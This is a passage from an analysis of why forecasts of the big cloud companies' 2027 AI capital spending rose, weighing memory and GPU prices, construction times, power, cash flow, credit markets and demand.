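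- Some suppliers wanted payment in advance to guarantee delivery, so cloud companies would have to spend cash earlier.

Higher prices make a company pay more for the same computers, while prepayment only changes when it pays. Suppose a cloud company orders $10 billion of memory for delivery in 2028, and the supplier asks for 30% upfront in 2027. The company pays $3 billion in 2027 and $7 billion in 2028, instead of all $10 billion in 2028. Including the deposit raises the 2027 forecast, even though the company hasn't bought any more memory.

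TrendForce's server forecasts suggest that rising prices matter about as much as rising volume. TrendForce expected AI server shipments to grow by almost 36% in 2027, and their total value to grow from about $479 billion to nearly $920 billion. At a constant average price, the total would reach only about $651 billion. The remaining $269 billion comes from a 41% increase in the average price.

That $269 billion is well above the $166 billion gap between Munster's forecast and the March consensus, but it covers every buyer in the world, and part of it pays for better machines. A new rack that costs 41% more may do several times as much work.

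Of all the parts, memory has risen in price most conspicuously. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that two kinds of memory chip, DRAM and NAND flash, would take 47% of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe. TrendForce forecast that month that capex would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, so memory would cost $884 billion, almost as much as TrendForce later expected the world's AI servers to cost with every part included. Servers and networking together took only about 65% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter. The estimate supports the claim that memory prices are pushing capex up, but it isn't reliable evidence of how much.

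Dell'Oro, another research firm, found that nearly all server makers benefited in the first quarter from higher prices caused by memory, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). Microsoft also mentioned higher component prices when it reported its $41 billion.

Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in the quarter to July, mainly because it sold more of them and less because prices rose, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Dell sells to many customers besides the hyperscalers, but its results suggest that in mid-2026 demand for more computers was still raising spending more than higher prices were. Prices may become more important in 2027, when buyers move to new racks with more memory.

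Morgan Stanley raised its 2027 forecast by 9% in July for different reasons. According to 钛媒体, it cited data center construction that now takes three years and a 20% increase in the cost of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. That increase would add $2.8 billion to Bernstein's estimate for the AI chips in a 1-gigawatt data center, more than the cost of the data center's gas plant.

Longer construction times can raise spending because a growing company has to start its larger future sites sooner. Suppose a company plans to open a $9 billion site at the start of 2028, a $12 billion site at the start of 2029 and an $18 billion site at the start of 2030.

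- If each site takes two years to build, the company spends $10.5 billion in 2027: half the cost of the first site and half the cost of the second.
- If each takes three years, it spends $13 billion in 2027: a third of the cost of all three.

The company builds the same sites for the same price, and its spending in 2027 is 24% higher.

If power plays a part in either firm's explanation, it is most likely through the extra construction time. Developers wait years for transformers and grid connections, so some of that time is probably spent waiting for electricity. But in that case the power shortage raises spending, and the companies faced that shortage whether or not they signed the pledge.

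TrendForce specializes in chips and memory, so it is more likely to notice rising memory prices than rising substation costs, and its list of reasons may be incomplete. But it estimated that its three reasons accounted for the whole $96 billion revision.

### What the companies said about power

None of the explanations of capex that Fitzgerald and Chittum quote from the October earnings calls mentions the pledge or company-owned power plants as a reason for higher spending, and neither does Hood's account of Microsoft's spending in the June quarter. If the pledge had raised capex noticeably, the companies would have had good reason to say so. They could have told shareholders that the spending kept them on good terms with the White House, and told voters that they were keeping their promise.

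The companies attributed their spending to customer demand and computing equipment. In February, a month before the signing, Alphabet said it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026 "to meet customer demand", according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that roughly two thirds of the company's June-quarter capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified his company's plans by saying he expected its cloud business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

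Hood's figures also put a rough limit on what Microsoft could have spent on power plants that quarter. Long-lived assets came to about $14 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data center sites. That leaves about $8 billion for all the land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment that Microsoft bought, plus any power plants.

Corio, Google's head of energy, made the remark closest to Munster's argument. On the November call about energy, Alphabet (2026) told investors that communities were asking harder questions about "who pays for grid growth". Corio said this change in public opinion had helped lead Google to consider how to gain more direct control of its energy projects, which can mean owning them. Public pressure over electricity bills may therefore be pushing at least one company toward the kind of spending Munster predicted, although Corio was explaining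 a change of strategy, not an increase in Alphabet's capex.

The companies didn't give power as a reason for spending more, but this is only moderate evidence that it added little to the estimates. Companies don't report their spending on generation separately, and an executive with a few minutes to explain $50 billion of capex may well leave out $1 billion of turbines. The omission is stronger evidence against a large effect. If power accounted for half of the $310 billion rise in the consensus, analysts would have had to add $155 billion for something the companies hadn't mentioned as a reason.

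### Falling cash flow and nervous lenders

The companies' combined free cash flow fell from $151 billion in the 12 months to June to $62 billion in the 12 months to September. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because of a European Commission fine and a large inventory bill. Amazon's 12-month free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion a year later, according to Chittum.

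If cash from operations stayed flat, the $310 billion increase in capex that analysts expect in 2027 would turn the $62 billion surplus into a shortfall of about $250 billion or more. Cash from operations is growing quickly (Microsoft's rose 30% in the June quarter), so the real shortfall should be smaller. But *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six large companies, including Munster's four, to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029.

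Shareholders reacted badly to some of the October results. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, the worst day in its history, and it lost about $500 billion of market value. Amazon's fell roughly 7% that evening. Capex alone doesn't explain these falls, because both companies also missed analysts' estimates of revenue and earnings. Google's search revenue grew 12%, when analysts had expected 15%. Microsoft also spent heavily, but its shares rose about 4% after its profits beat expectations and its Azure cloud business grew 48%.

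Investors seem willing to accept very high capital spending from a company whose revenue is growing fast enough. They would judge spending on power the same way, but it would be harder to justify because a more expensive source of electricity adds no revenue unless it lets a data center open sooner.

Lenders have also become more cautious. 龙 reported that the five largest hyperscalers issued $229 billion of bonds in roughly the first nine months of 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Since early June, the credit spreads of Amazon, Google and Meta (the extra interest they pay compared with the government) have risen by 13 to 16 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

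An extra 15 basis points on all $229 billion would directly cost the companies about $344 million a year, less than they spend on capex in a single day. The increase matters as a sign that lenders might eventually refuse to provide the much larger sums needed for 2027.

Smaller companies have already had that problem. The yield on a five-year bond from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose from 10% in July to 15% in October, according to Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years. Hyperscalers are far safer borrowers, but they rent capacity from other firms, and trouble at those firms could delay the hyperscalers' plans or force them to build more themselves.

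Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies, thinks credit markets could end the boom. He suggested in November that capital spending might peak in 2026, or at least pause for a mid-cycle adjustment. If it did peak then, the four companies would spend no more than about $730 billion in 2027, and the consensus would be at least $310 billion too high. Munster's 40% would also be less accurate than the 14% he criticized.

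Wood mainly argues that too much depends on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of June, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle had signed contracts for $2.34 trillion of future revenue, about half of it owed by these two companies, neither of which was profitable. The hyperscalers build data centers because they expect these payments, and Wood compares this to the lending that preceded the 2008 housing crisis. The comparison is weaker for Microsoft and Google than for a firm that has borrowed heavily to serve a single tenant, because they could use the computers themselves or rent them out if one of the two customers failed.

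Some investors were lowering their expectations by November. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower told CNBC that data center spending by 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion, not the $7 trillion her firm had projected. Her new range averages $750 billion to $1 trillion a year over four years. Vanguard's consensus figures for 2027 to 2030 total $4.6 trillion, so her estimate suggests that spending could fall short of the consensus. But it is little guide to 2027 spending, since the shortfall could come entirely in later years.

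### The companies' reply

The companies answer that they can't build fast enough. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said in October. Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, less than analysts predicted, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Those delays also led it to cut its plan for 2026 by $5 billion. If the suppliers deliver in 2027, the delay will only move capex from 2026 to 2027, so the cut isn't a sign of weaker demand.

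Asked about the cost of Amazon's plans, Jassy replied, "We can fund this plan." He is probably right about 2027, because Amazon can borrow a great deal. But the shareholders who sold were worried about whether the spending would earn an adequate return, and his answer doesn't settle that.

Prices for computing support the claim that demand is strong. Thoelcke reports that Oracle renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium and that CoreWeave's prices for older Nvidia chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said the company was "largely sold out through 2027". Sellers have an incentive to talk up demand, but customers don't usually pay more for four-year-old chips when capacity is plentiful.

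Strong demand doesn't fully answer Wood, because a large share of it comes from AI companies that depend on investors' money. If those investors lost confidence, orders could fall quickly, even though every chip is in use today. Suppliers' signed contracts make a collapse less likely in 2027 than in 2028 or later, when much more of the planned spending is uncommitted.
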